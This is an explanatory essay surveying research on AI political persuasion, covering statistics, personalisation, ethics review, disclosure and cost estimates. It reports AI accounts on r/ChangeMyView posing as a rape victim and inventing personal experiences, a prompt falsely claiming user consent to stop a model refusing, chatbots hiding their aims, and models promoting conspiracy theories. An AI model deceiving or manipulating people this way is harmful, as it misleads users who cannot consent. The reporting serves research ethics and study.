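Researchers often disagree about which tests to count when correcting for multiple comparisons. According to the *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of *Nature*'s referees asked Lin and colleagues to make this correction because their supplement contained more than 40 outcome models. Lin and colleagues replied that each experiment had only one or two preregistered outcomes, with an obvious predicted direction. That is a fair defence of the main result, but it doesn't cover claims about particular topics or groups of voters. They added corrected values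 throughout and labelled the unplanned analyses as post hoc. One contrast, between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics, was no longer statistically significant, and they deleted the sentence interpreting it.

The referee had also expected a result with a p-value of 0.038 to fail, but it passed. Lin and colleagues used a refinement of Benjamini–Hochberg that sets looser limits when many of the other tests are highly significant. The ordinary version also does this to some extent. If the team in the table added 20 tests that were certain to succeed, the result with a p-value of 0.045 would rank 24th of 25, its limit would rise to 0.048, and it would pass. A team should therefore decide which tests belong together before it sees the results.

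### Why the winner looks too good

Corrections adjust p-values but not the estimates. When a team picks the best of many conditions, the estimate for that condition is usually too high, because it probably ranked first partly by luck. Suppose eight prompts all have a true effect of 9 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. On average, the highest estimate will be 10.4 points, and the lowest will be nearly 3 points below it.

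Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its effect with another. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of this method, called cross-fitting, to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. Their algorithm predicted each conversation's result without having been trained on it. A team with too little data to split can pull extreme estimates towards the average or test the winning condition again on new participants.

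### The dispute over the information prompt

In the 2025 British experiments, the information prompt beat a bare instruction to persuade by 2.3 points out of 100 (interval 1.8 to 2.8). Chen and colleagues used the same prompt in the United States and found no overall advantage. They concluded that it makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

The table shows the effect with the information prompt minus the effect with the plain one. The August surveys used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1, and the November survey used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The middle column averages the two issues and converts the five-point scale to 0–100. (Its Grok figure relies partly on Grok's average across both prompts.)

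| Model | August, people on the chatbot's side (percentage points) | August, full scale (points out of 100) | November, people on the chatbot's side (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.7 | +2.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.9 | −2.3 |
| Grok | +0.8 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT | −4.4 | −2.3 | −9.4 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. In August, the information prompt made no overall difference to the share of people who took the chatbot's side. On the full scale, which is closer to what the British experiments used, the average gain was about 1.0 point (interval roughly −0.2 to 2.1). Excluding GPT-4.1, it was about 2 points, very near the British figure.

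The evidence for GPT's drop is stronger. The drop appeared on both issues and both outcomes in August, and again in November with a newer model. The researchers assigned models and prompts at random within each survey, so differences between British and American participants can't explain why GPT dropped and Claude did not. The August gains for Claude and Grok were under 1 percentage point, with margins of error of about 3 points, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the paper's abstract implies.

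GPT-4.5 and the newer version of GPT-4o benefited from the prompt more than the older GPT-4o did in Britain, so OpenAI's models do not seem to respond badly to it in general. The effect seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on the issue, since Chen and colleagues tested only two issues.

Their analysis of the November transcripts offers a possible reason. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to suggest concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and these suggestions were associated with larger shifts in attitude, while citing sources and numbers was not. The information prompt may have displaced something GPT-5 was already doing well. But a chatbot may also suggest action because the participant has started to agree, so this explanation remains a guess. Nobody can check whether GPT-4.1 behaved the same way, because a technical fault prevented the August survey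 from recording any of its conversations.

Lin and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade much less without facts doesn't settle the dispute either. Their instruction also banned rationality, critical thinking and alternative explanations. Removing reasoned argument is a different test from asking a model for more facts than it would normally give. One referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing", and Lin and colleagues then published sample replies, which were coherent but repeatedly mentioned ships, captains and gardens.

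### The dispute over personalisation

Four sets of experiments produced conflicting results on whether an AI persuades better when it knows something about the listener. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues tailored advertisements and climate appeals to people's psychological profiles. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Argyle and colleagues ran the third set, and Hackenburg and colleagues ran the fourth.

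| Study | Format | What the AI knew | Size | Gain from personalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Messages by ChatGPT | Personality, ideology or moral values | 1,788 people in seven sub-studies | Significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debates with GPT-4 | Demographic details | 150 debates per condition | Odds of agreement up by about 50% |
| Argyle and colleagues | Single messages by GPT-4 | Personal traits and beliefs | 3,681 people in two experiments | None detected |
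| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversations with many models | First rating, reasons for it and, in later studies, nine further details | 76,977 participants | 0.43 points out of 100 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The 50% figure for Salvi and colleagues is much lower than the one people usually quote because it isolates the effect of personalisation. The usual figure compares a personalised GPT-4 with a human who had no personal details, so it combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of being an AI. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, calls personalisation a "decisive factor" and cites the 81.2% increase in the odds from the published version of the study. In the preprint, GPT-4 raised the odds by 81.7% with personal details and 21.3% without them, and the ratio of those odds ratios (1.817 and 1.213) is 1.5. If the groups were equally noisy,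 the interval for personalisation alone runs from about 4% to 116%. In a study of this size, an increase below about 45% could not have been significant, so any significant result was likely to be an overestimate.

The null results do not rule out a small benefit from personalisation. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 percentage points. Their messages moved people by only 2.5 to 4 points, so personalisation could have added a quarter to the effect without their noticing. Hackenburg and colleagues found a statistically significant gain of 0.43 points, but detecting a gain that small would take about 27,500 people per group, even after adjusting for first answers. All four studies are therefore compatible with a small benefit, though their results conflict on whether it can be large.

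*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results conflict because the studies used different types of information, and that psychological traits work better than demographics. That fits Matz and colleagues' results, but Salvi and colleagues found a benefit with demographics. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their models people's own reasons for their views, which would presumably be more useful in a political argument than a personality score.

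A profile may also add little because every chatbot already personalises to some extent by replying to what people say. If so, profiles should help more in single messages than in conversations, but Salvi and colleagues found a benefit in live debates, and Argyle and colleagues found none with single messages. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told a chatbot to use only arguments that would appeal to all voters, and it was not significantly less persuasive. Their first draft had emphasised personalisation because the more persuasive conversations contained more of it. They changed this after referees asked them to randomise the strategies.

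Differences in what studies measured may explain some of the positive results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats such ratings and changes in attitude as separate outcomes.

The best-supported explanation is that the average benefit in political persuasion is small and that small studies overestimate it when they detect it. The benefit may be larger for consumer products or with better data. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made a similar point about their earlier null result, which came from one model and one way of prompting it. They expected other experiments to find some benefit.

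### What the 2025 meta-analysis can support

A meta-analysis pools studies to estimate an effect more precisely than a single study would allow. Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 estimates from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. The interval for that difference runs from −0.05 to 0.09 SD. The average is hard to interpret, though, because about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

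The model, the conversation design and the topic seemed to explain most of those differences, but the analysis fitted six coefficients to 12 estimates, and with so few estimates almost any set of factors would explain a lot. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn about overfitting. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. All the GPT-3 estimates came from single messages and all the Claude estimates from conversations, so the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of the model from that of the format. The paper also counts seven single-message and five interactive estimates in one place, which matches its list of studies, but eight and four in another.

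The meta-analysis also had to leave out four papers whose authors didn't supply the necessary statistics, and one of its two checks suggested that small studies were skewing the results. Its search ended on 22 May 2025, so the newest model it included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is a fair summary of the early research, but the later contest with elite debaters is better evidence about how AI now compares with skilled people.

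### Repeating a study after the model has gone

Developers often withdraw commercial models within a year or two, so a team repeating an experiment may not be able to use the same model. A model's name isn't enough to identify it, since two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points in Britain. Researchers should publish the version, date, settings and full prompts. In every study, they can also test the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. If its effect is the same in two surveys a year apart, but the newest commercial model has a larger effect than earlier ones did, the increase is probably due to the technology rather than a change in the participants.

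Researchers can still test a general claim on a new model. *Nature*'s referees asked Lin and colleagues to show that their results didn't depend on one system. In the new experiments, participants talked to one of three models in Canada and one of two in Poland, and the models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. The referees also noticed that one analysis included only 99 people, and asked for the number of people in every combination of conditions. Lin and colleagues added these numbers, along with the diagrams the referees had requested showing how many people dropped out at each stage.

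They published their prompts, numerical data and analysis code but refused a request to publish the conversations and the chatbot's software, which they release only to researchers they have vetted. They worry that someone could use this material to train a more persuasive model. That worry is reasonable, since Hackenburg and colleagues used past conversations in this way. As a result, though, outsiders can't readily check whether the chatbot followed its instructions or whether the fact-checking was sound. Vetted access is a reasonable compromise if the team answers requests promptly and someone else can take over when they move on.

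### Participants who may not be people

Nearly all these studies recruit through online panels, where people earn money for each survey and can save time by letting an AI answer. A persuasion study may then be measuring one language model's effect on another rather than on a person.

Random assignment spreads participants who answer with AI evenly between the groups, but they can still bias the estimate. Suppose a chatbot moves real people by 8 points, and AI writes the answers for a tenth of the sample. If the AI answers never change, the measured effect falls to 7.2, and the study needs about 23% more participants to keep the same statistical power. If they shift by 30 points because the AI tends to agree with good arguments, the measured effect rises to 10.2. Researchers can't tell in advance which will happen, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

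In 2024 and 2025, Argyle and colleagues used reCAPTCHA to screen participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues used a short writing task. Neither is likely to stop a current model. More useful signs of AI use include pasted text, implausibly fast typing and polished paragraphs where most people write fragments. Participants in Chen and colleagues' surveys typed a median of only 68 words in the whole conversation. Teams can also run part of the study in person, or with a panel that verifies identities, and check whether the effect is the same.

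Researchers should screen out suspicious participants before random assignment, for example by having everyone answer an open question in a box that records typing. Removing participants after assignment can mean the groups are no longer comparable. A persuasive chatbot asks harder questions than one that chats about holidays, so more people in the persuasion group may paste in answers from another AI. Removing everyone who pasted text would then take more people out of that group than out of the control group.

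## Ethics review, consent and debriefing

A team usually needs approval from an ethics board before it tests its chatbot on people. The board, called an institutional review board at American universities, judges whether a study treats people acceptably. For the drinks-tax study, it would ask what participants are agreeing to, what the team is hiding from them and whether anyone could end up worse off.

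### What a board asks

Informed consent means that people know what a study involves and can refuse or leave. Persuasion researchers rarely tell participants everything. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, used a common compromise. On the consent form, the researchers told people that they would talk to an AI about a fictional situation, that some of the content might be mildly persuasive and that they could stop at any time. The researchers also disclosed that they would hold back some details to keep the results valid. Participants learned about the hidden incentives at the end.

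Withholding a detail is easier to justify than stating a falsehood. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Akbulut and colleagues told some participants they were testing a new investment or health platform, and told others that local non-profits were partners in the research. The non-profits didn't exist, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look them up.

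Ethics boards also ask who might be hurt. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was undergoing treatment. The remaining participants took on a role in hypothetical scenarios. The screening protects vulnerable people, but it means researchers learn little about the people a real manipulator would probably find easiest to exploit.

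A persuasion study can affect people who never consented to it, for example by changing the result of an election. Suppose a team offers a persuasive chatbot to 20,000 voters in a town, 5% of them use it, and one in ten of those users switches to the candidate it supports. Those 100 switches change the margin between the two candidates by 200 votes. Few national elections are that close, but some local ones are. Randomising which side the chatbot argues for reduces the problem, though the effects cancel only if the chatbot is equally persuasive for both sides.

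Chat transcripts raise a newer privacy concern. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) points out that people tell chatbots about their health, politics and suspicions in enough detail that someone might recognise them even without a name. Personal information was redacted from the transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy experiments before their release, but Wardle and her co-authors say this isn't standard practice.

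### Exemptions and waivers in the United States

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules, applies to research that federal agencies conduct or support, and many universities apply similar standards to the rest of their research. Under these rules, a study of adults can be exempt from full review if it is a "benign behavioral intervention", which must be brief, harmless and painless. The researchers must also have no reason to expect a significant and lasting bad effect, or to think that participants will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. Participants must agree beforehand. If the researchers mislead participants about the study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if the participants agreed in advance to be unaware or misled. The exemption also sets conditions on how researchers record identifying information.

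The condition about lasting effects is awkward for persuasion research because many teams hope to find an effect that lasts. A lasting effect is a reason to refuse the exemption if a chatbot teaches people something false about diabetes, but it does no harm if what they learn is true.

A waiver is different, because it lets researchers experiment on people who haven't agreed to anything. A board can grant one only if:

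- the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people meet in daily life or routine tests;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
- any identifiable private information is needed in identifiable form;
- the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare;
- people receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

Under the principles the American Political Science Association adopted in 2020, researchers should consider a study's wider effects on society and politics as well as its effects on participants. They should generally avoid deception and seek consent, especially where people would plausibly refuse if asked. They should not compromise a political process for research without the consent of the people directly involved. Researchers who depart from the principles should explain why in their publications, and an ethics board's approval doesn't relieve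 them of responsibility.

### Yale's exemption and Google DeepMind's board

Yale's Human Subjects Committee deemed the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues exempt. The paper reports this in a footnote without giving reasons, but they are fairly easy to guess. The chatbots argued about the minimum wage and college tuition, which adults often hear debated, and in the conversation the team published, the chatbot said it was there to persuade.

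Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal board chaired by independent academics, supervised the company's manipulation study. The Common Rule generally doesn't require a company to seek review for a study that receives no federal money, so Google DeepMind did more than the rule required. There was also more to review in this study because the chatbots hid their goals and some were told to use guilt and fear.

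The weakness is that the company appoints the board that judges research on its own product. An independent chair helps, but outsiders would learn more if they could see the conditions the board imposed. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments instead went through committees at Oxford and MIT and a board at the UK AI Security Institute. Having three reviews makes it harder for a sponsor to approve its own work unchallenged, though it doesn't guarantee a better decision.

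### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to posts without telling the forum's users. Language models drafted 16 replies to each post, and another model chose one to publish after a random delay. The researchers say they checked every comment by hand for harmful content.

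The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. To tailor some replies, the researchers had a separate model read users' posting histories and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. That model's instructions, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, included the false statement that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing.

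In April 2024, a researcher then at the university presented the study to an ethics committee as one of four. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice wasn't binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not heed it.

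The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users about it on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university would not try to block publication because it judged the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit then threatened legal action and banned the accounts used in the experiment. The researchers apologised, took their draft paper offline and decided not to publish. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

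The university also disclaimed responsibility, saying in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher left in September and started the experiment only afterwards. This is odd, given that the university had issued a warning. Nobody seems to have been clearly in charge of the study once the person who proposed it had left, and other universities could have the same gap.

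#### How many comments?

Published totals differ. The moderators reported about 1,700 comments, the technology news site The Decoder reported 1,783, and the archive that Reddit let the moderators release contains 1,532. The simplest explanation is that 1,783 counts everything the accounts posted and that some comments were gone before the archive was compiled, but nobody has published an explanation for the difference of 251.

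The number of accounts varies because it fell during the experiment. In Ho's Washington Post report, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers say that they launched 34 accounts and that Reddit hid the posts of 21 within two weeks, leaving 13. According to the report, these 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be their combined rate, because over about 120 days it comes to 1,200 to 1,800 comments, whereas the same rate for each account would give at least 15,600.

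#### The defence and the case against it

The researchers' best argument for not telling people about the experiment was realism. Earlier experiments mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were in a study, whereas a propagandist would give no warning. The researchers also chose a forum where people ask to have their views challenged, and the study's comments were a tiny share of the roughly 7,000 posted there each day.

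Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell argued that it had damaged the forum, because members may no longer trust that they are talking to people. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, objected that the researchers had deliberately broken a community's rules, and he also thought the science was dubious. Some users asked how the researchers could know that the accounts they were persuading belonged to humans.

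The American conditions for waiving consent didn't apply in Zurich, but they help sort out these arguments. The realism argument is relevant to only one condition, that the research could not practicably be done with consent. It doesn't fully establish even that condition, because the team could have asked the moderators without alerting each user. The moderators say they would have refused, but a likely refusal doesn't make asking impracticable, and under the political scientists' principles it is a reason to ask.

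The other conditions look worse for the researchers. Being profiled by a machine that then poses as a rape survivor arguably goes beyond the ordinary risk of arguing with strangers on that forum. The team could also have tested whether AI persuades people without profiling them. And the users learned about the experiment from the moderators, more than a month after it ended. The importance of the question doesn't make up for all this, particularly as the moderators have previously helped researchers who approached them first.

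#### What the comments contained

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 released comments. They had a language model label each one:

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the user | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a study or law | 74.8% |
| Conceded something or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Claimed authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
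| Referred to an identity of the user | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity of its own | 42.9% |

The figure for personal experience is the most damning, because a language model has none. If the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments relied partly on invented experiences, so invented identities like those the moderators had picked out were a routine part of how the accounts argued.

The figure for users' identities is less reliable. It is supposed to count references to the person the AI was answering, but the published examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. It also doesn't measure how often the profiling shaped a reply, and nobody outside the team can work that out because the archive doesn't record which comments were personalised.

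Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for cues that encourage mental shortcuts. The most common, found in 43.8% of comments, was using a vivid case as evidence of how often something happens. They report that human commenters on the forum claim authority much less often than the accounts did, but that comparison relies on other studies of different threads. The text of the comments doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind, which the team tried to measure by counting the awards that forum users give for persuasive replies.

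### When honesty changes the result

The Zurich researchers were right that what people know can change the effect. Two recent experiments show how large the change is and which information matters.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran theirs in July 2026, in the week before an EU rule took effect that requires chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI. All 1,500 British participants talked to the same chatbot, which had instructions to persuade them with facts and to conceal that aim. Only what they saw on the survey page differed:

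| What people saw | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made practically no difference. After adjusting for first ratings, the gap between the group shown only the label and the group shown no label was 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). At least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. Revealing the chatbot's aim cut the shift in ratings by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who were shown the aim also found the conversation more manipulative and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind it.

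These are changes from before to after, because no group had a neutral chat. If ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, as in the drinks-tax example, the chatbot's own effect fell by about 60%, from 10.6 points to 4.3. The disclosure also included the chatbot's instruction to hide its aim, so some people may have been reacting to the secrecy. Some may also have been persuaded but unwilling to admit it.

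A much vaguer warning may also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and the researchers also told some participants which side it would take. In the pooled data, warnings reduced the shift in opinion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Knowing the chatbot's side made no detectable difference.

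The estimate that warnings cut persuasion by about half depends on how the results are averaged. In points, warnings reduced the shift by about 2.1, and the average shift without a warning was 8.4, which suggests a cut of about a quarter. These two averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3). There is good evidence that warnings reduce persuasion, but the estimate of "about half" is less certain than its interval suggests.

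The wording of a consent form is therefore part of the experiment. If an ethics board requires the sentence "This chatbot will try to change your mind", the drinks-tax effect might fall from 8 points to 4, and the study would need about 1,770 people instead of 440 to detect it. The 4-point estimate would be right for a campaign that declares its aim, and the 8-point estimate for one that doesn't. Consent forms and introductions also vary between published studies, which is another reason to compare their effects cautiously.

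A good solution is to ask all participants to consent to having some details withheld, then randomise who learns the chatbot's aim before the conversation and tell the rest afterwards. This lets the researchers measure the chatbot's effect both on people who know its aim and on people who don't.

### Studies that spread false beliefs

Some teams go further and have a chatbot argue for things that are untrue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for it or against it. In three of the four experiments, and for three of the four models in the last, belief moved in whichever direction the researchers chose:

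| Model | Arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against the theory when told to promote it, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points. On average, truth had no consistent advantage unless the instructions or the model's safeguards provided one. The study had no neutral-chat group, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change in such groups.

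Arguing against a theory affected what people said they would post online more than arguing for it did. In the last experiment, arguing against the theory cut the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, while arguing for the theory raised that proportion by under 9 points with every model. The researchers used mock posts to avoid causing anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

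MIT's committee deemed the study exempt. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. But the design is defensible mainly because of the debriefing. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

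In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. The corrections also reversed the effect in the last experiment. On average, participants ended slightly more sceptical than they began.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether the harm was undone. Costello and colleagues took the last rating right after the correction, when people had just learned that the AI had misled them and could easily tell which answer the researchers hoped for. This kind of correction is itself a debunking chat, and the effect of such chats lasted two months in the 2024 conspiracy experiments. But nobody has checked whether it lasts as well in people an AI has just talked into the belief. Even with an average below the starting point, a few people may still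 have believed more than before.

The correction may also have missed some of the damage. Arguing for one theory raised belief in others that the chatbot hadn't mentioned, but the final rating covered only the theory under discussion. Accurate facts can also mislead, and a correction that lists false statements would not address them. When required to use accurate arguments, the chatbot still raised belief by 4.6 points. In the first three experiments, people who heard the case against a theory got no corrective chat, although 11.8% of the relevant claims made to them by the model without safeguards were false. The researchers extended the correction to both groups in the fourth experiment.

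### Designing the debriefing

Debriefing means telling participants after a study what was done, why, and which statements were false. Its form should depend on what the chatbot did. Schoenegger and colleagues ran quiz experiments comparing AI with paid human persuaders, in which the persuaders sometimes argued for wrong answers. They later told participants the right answers and whether their persuader had been a human or an AI. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which at least checked that they had understood the explanation.

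Wardle and colleagues argue that the usual guidance was written for people who have read one false article, and may not be enough after a chatbot has spent several turns adapting to someone's own reasons. They also worry that people who resist may leave with a firmer belief than before or a lasting distrust of chatbots. In the 2024 transcripts, one participant told the chatbot, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Such anger doesn't prove that either happened, but researchers can check by comparing how many people in the treatment and control groups moved away from the chatbot's position.

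A full debriefing right after a conversation with a chatbot would spoil a follow-up a month later, because the follow-up would measure the combined effect of both. Waiting is reasonable if the chatbot made an honest case for a drinks tax. If it told lies, researchers should correct them the same day and accept that they can't measure how long the effect would have lasted. If it argued about an election, the debriefing has to come before people vote.

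### A checklist for a first review

A board that has never seen an AI persuasion study could put these questions to the team:

1. **What exactly will people read before they agree?** If the form leaves out the chatbot's aim, it should say that the researchers are withholding some details.
2. **Which false statements will the researchers themselves make?** The team should list each one, including invented charities and made-up partners, and explain why the study needs it.
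3. **May the chatbot lie?** If the question is how persuasive AI is in general, an instruction to stay accurate costs little. Someone should still check the facts in a pilot, because models don't always obey.
4. **Will it pretend to be a person?** Invented trauma or professional credentials need a far stronger justification than a neutral persona.
5. **Who is most likely to be hurt?** Nobody can read a chatbot's replies in advance, so the team needs a plan for a participant who becomes distressed or mentions self-harm.
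6. **Who is affected without having agreed?** For an online community, the team should ask the moderators and accept a refusal. For an election, it should estimate how many votes could change.
7. **What will the team infer about people?** Guessing someone's ethnicity or politics from old posts needs that person's permission, even if the posts are public.
8. **Who will see the transcripts?** The AI company may receive them as well as the researchers. Redaction and vetted access are safer than posting everything online.
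9. **How will the team know that the debriefing worked?** It should measure false beliefs again, ideally some weeks later, and send the correction to people who quit halfway.
10. **Who can stop the study?** The approval should name someone who remains responsible if the lead researcher changes jobs, and say which of the board's conditions are binding.

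## Estimating effects outside the survey

Nearly everyone in these experiments agreed to talk to a chatbot, and researchers paid most of them. A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. Suppose the drinks-tax team texts all 100,000 voters in a town, and 2% of them hold a ten-minute conversation with the chatbot. An 8-point effect on those 2,000 people would move average opinion among the town's voters by only 0.16 points.

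### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message and then either accepts or rejects it. In their 2025 paper on the risks of persuasive chatbots, Chen and colleagues pointed out that existing research had concentrated on the second step. The two combine in a simple formula:

population effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

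A survey experiment estimates the effect of a persuasive message with the share of people exposed to it set at 100%. Outside the survey, that share depends on whether people encounter the message at all, and for how long. David Rand, who worked on the voter experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, also stresses the importance of exposure. Chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which AIhub calls a high bar to clear.

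The effect in the formula has to be the effect on the people a campaign reaches, who may be easier or harder to persuade than survey volunteers. The formula also assumes that nobody else changes their mind, which is wrong if the people who talked to the chatbot then persuade their friends.

### Why reach usually matters more

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the size of the audience generally determines how much influence digital content has, because audiences vary so much. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content. Very persuasive messages are rarely tens or hundreds of times as persuasive as average ones. Here is the argument with invented numbers, for an electorate of a million:

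| Message | People reached | Effect on each | Average shift in the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10,000 | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| Three times as persuasive | 10,000 | 3 points | 0.03 points |
| Fifty times the audience | 500,000 | 1 point | 0.5 points |

Campaigns' own tests support the claim that persuasiveness varies little. In the 2018 races in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, an advertisement two standard deviations above average would have been only 2.2 times as persuasive as the average one (2.3 + 2 × 1.4 = 5.1 points, compared with 2.3).

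Doubling a message's persuasiveness has the same effect as doubling its audience, and a campaign that already reaches everyone it can afford to reach can gain influence only by improving its messages. But a more persuasive format may attract fewer people. In the 2026 immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a video. If those effects carried over to a real campaign, switching from videos to chatbots would increase its influence only if the chatbots reached more than about two-thirds as many people.

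### The price of a conversation

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuading one voter with an advertisement or a chatbot. They started from a survey in which a video and a chatbot each raised support for in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later.

The estimate for advertisements assumes a price of $50 per 1,000 views on YouTube. It also reduces the survey effect to 1% of its size, because people at home watch less attentively than participants told to watch carefully. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, so persuading one person takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

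For chatbots, they bought real conversations and assumed that the full 5-point effect would carry over, so that 20 conversations persuade one person:

| Source of participants | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, an online survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

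Chatbots look cheaper here mainly because of the 1% assumption. Chen and colleagues had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect an advertisement would have in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the researchers used the lowest. Other choices reverse the result:

| Share of the survey effect that carries over | Advertisement | Chatbot |
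|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (as published) | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340–530 |

Chen and colleagues disclose these assumptions. One reason to discount chatbots less is that the price of a chatbot conversation covers only people who replied, while the price of an advertisement includes viewers who looked away. But they counted a single message from a user as a conversation, while survey participants typically sent four. Requiring two messages raises the $53 figure to $73. The transcripts also suggested that Meta users engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did. A "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who changed their view of a tuition policy, which might not change their vote.

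The findings on scale are more robust. Even when offered $1, only 73 (0.9%) of the 8,253 Meta users who saw the advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000 of them, and the true number might be lower because people may trust a university's advertisement more than a campaign's. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, of whom the chatbot could persuade about 5,500.

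Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, cites these cost estimates in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) as a sign that AI persuasion is now very cheap, at least in theory. The estimates are too sensitive to their assumptions to support that claim. They fit better with his main argument that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

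### AI texts in the 2026 midterms

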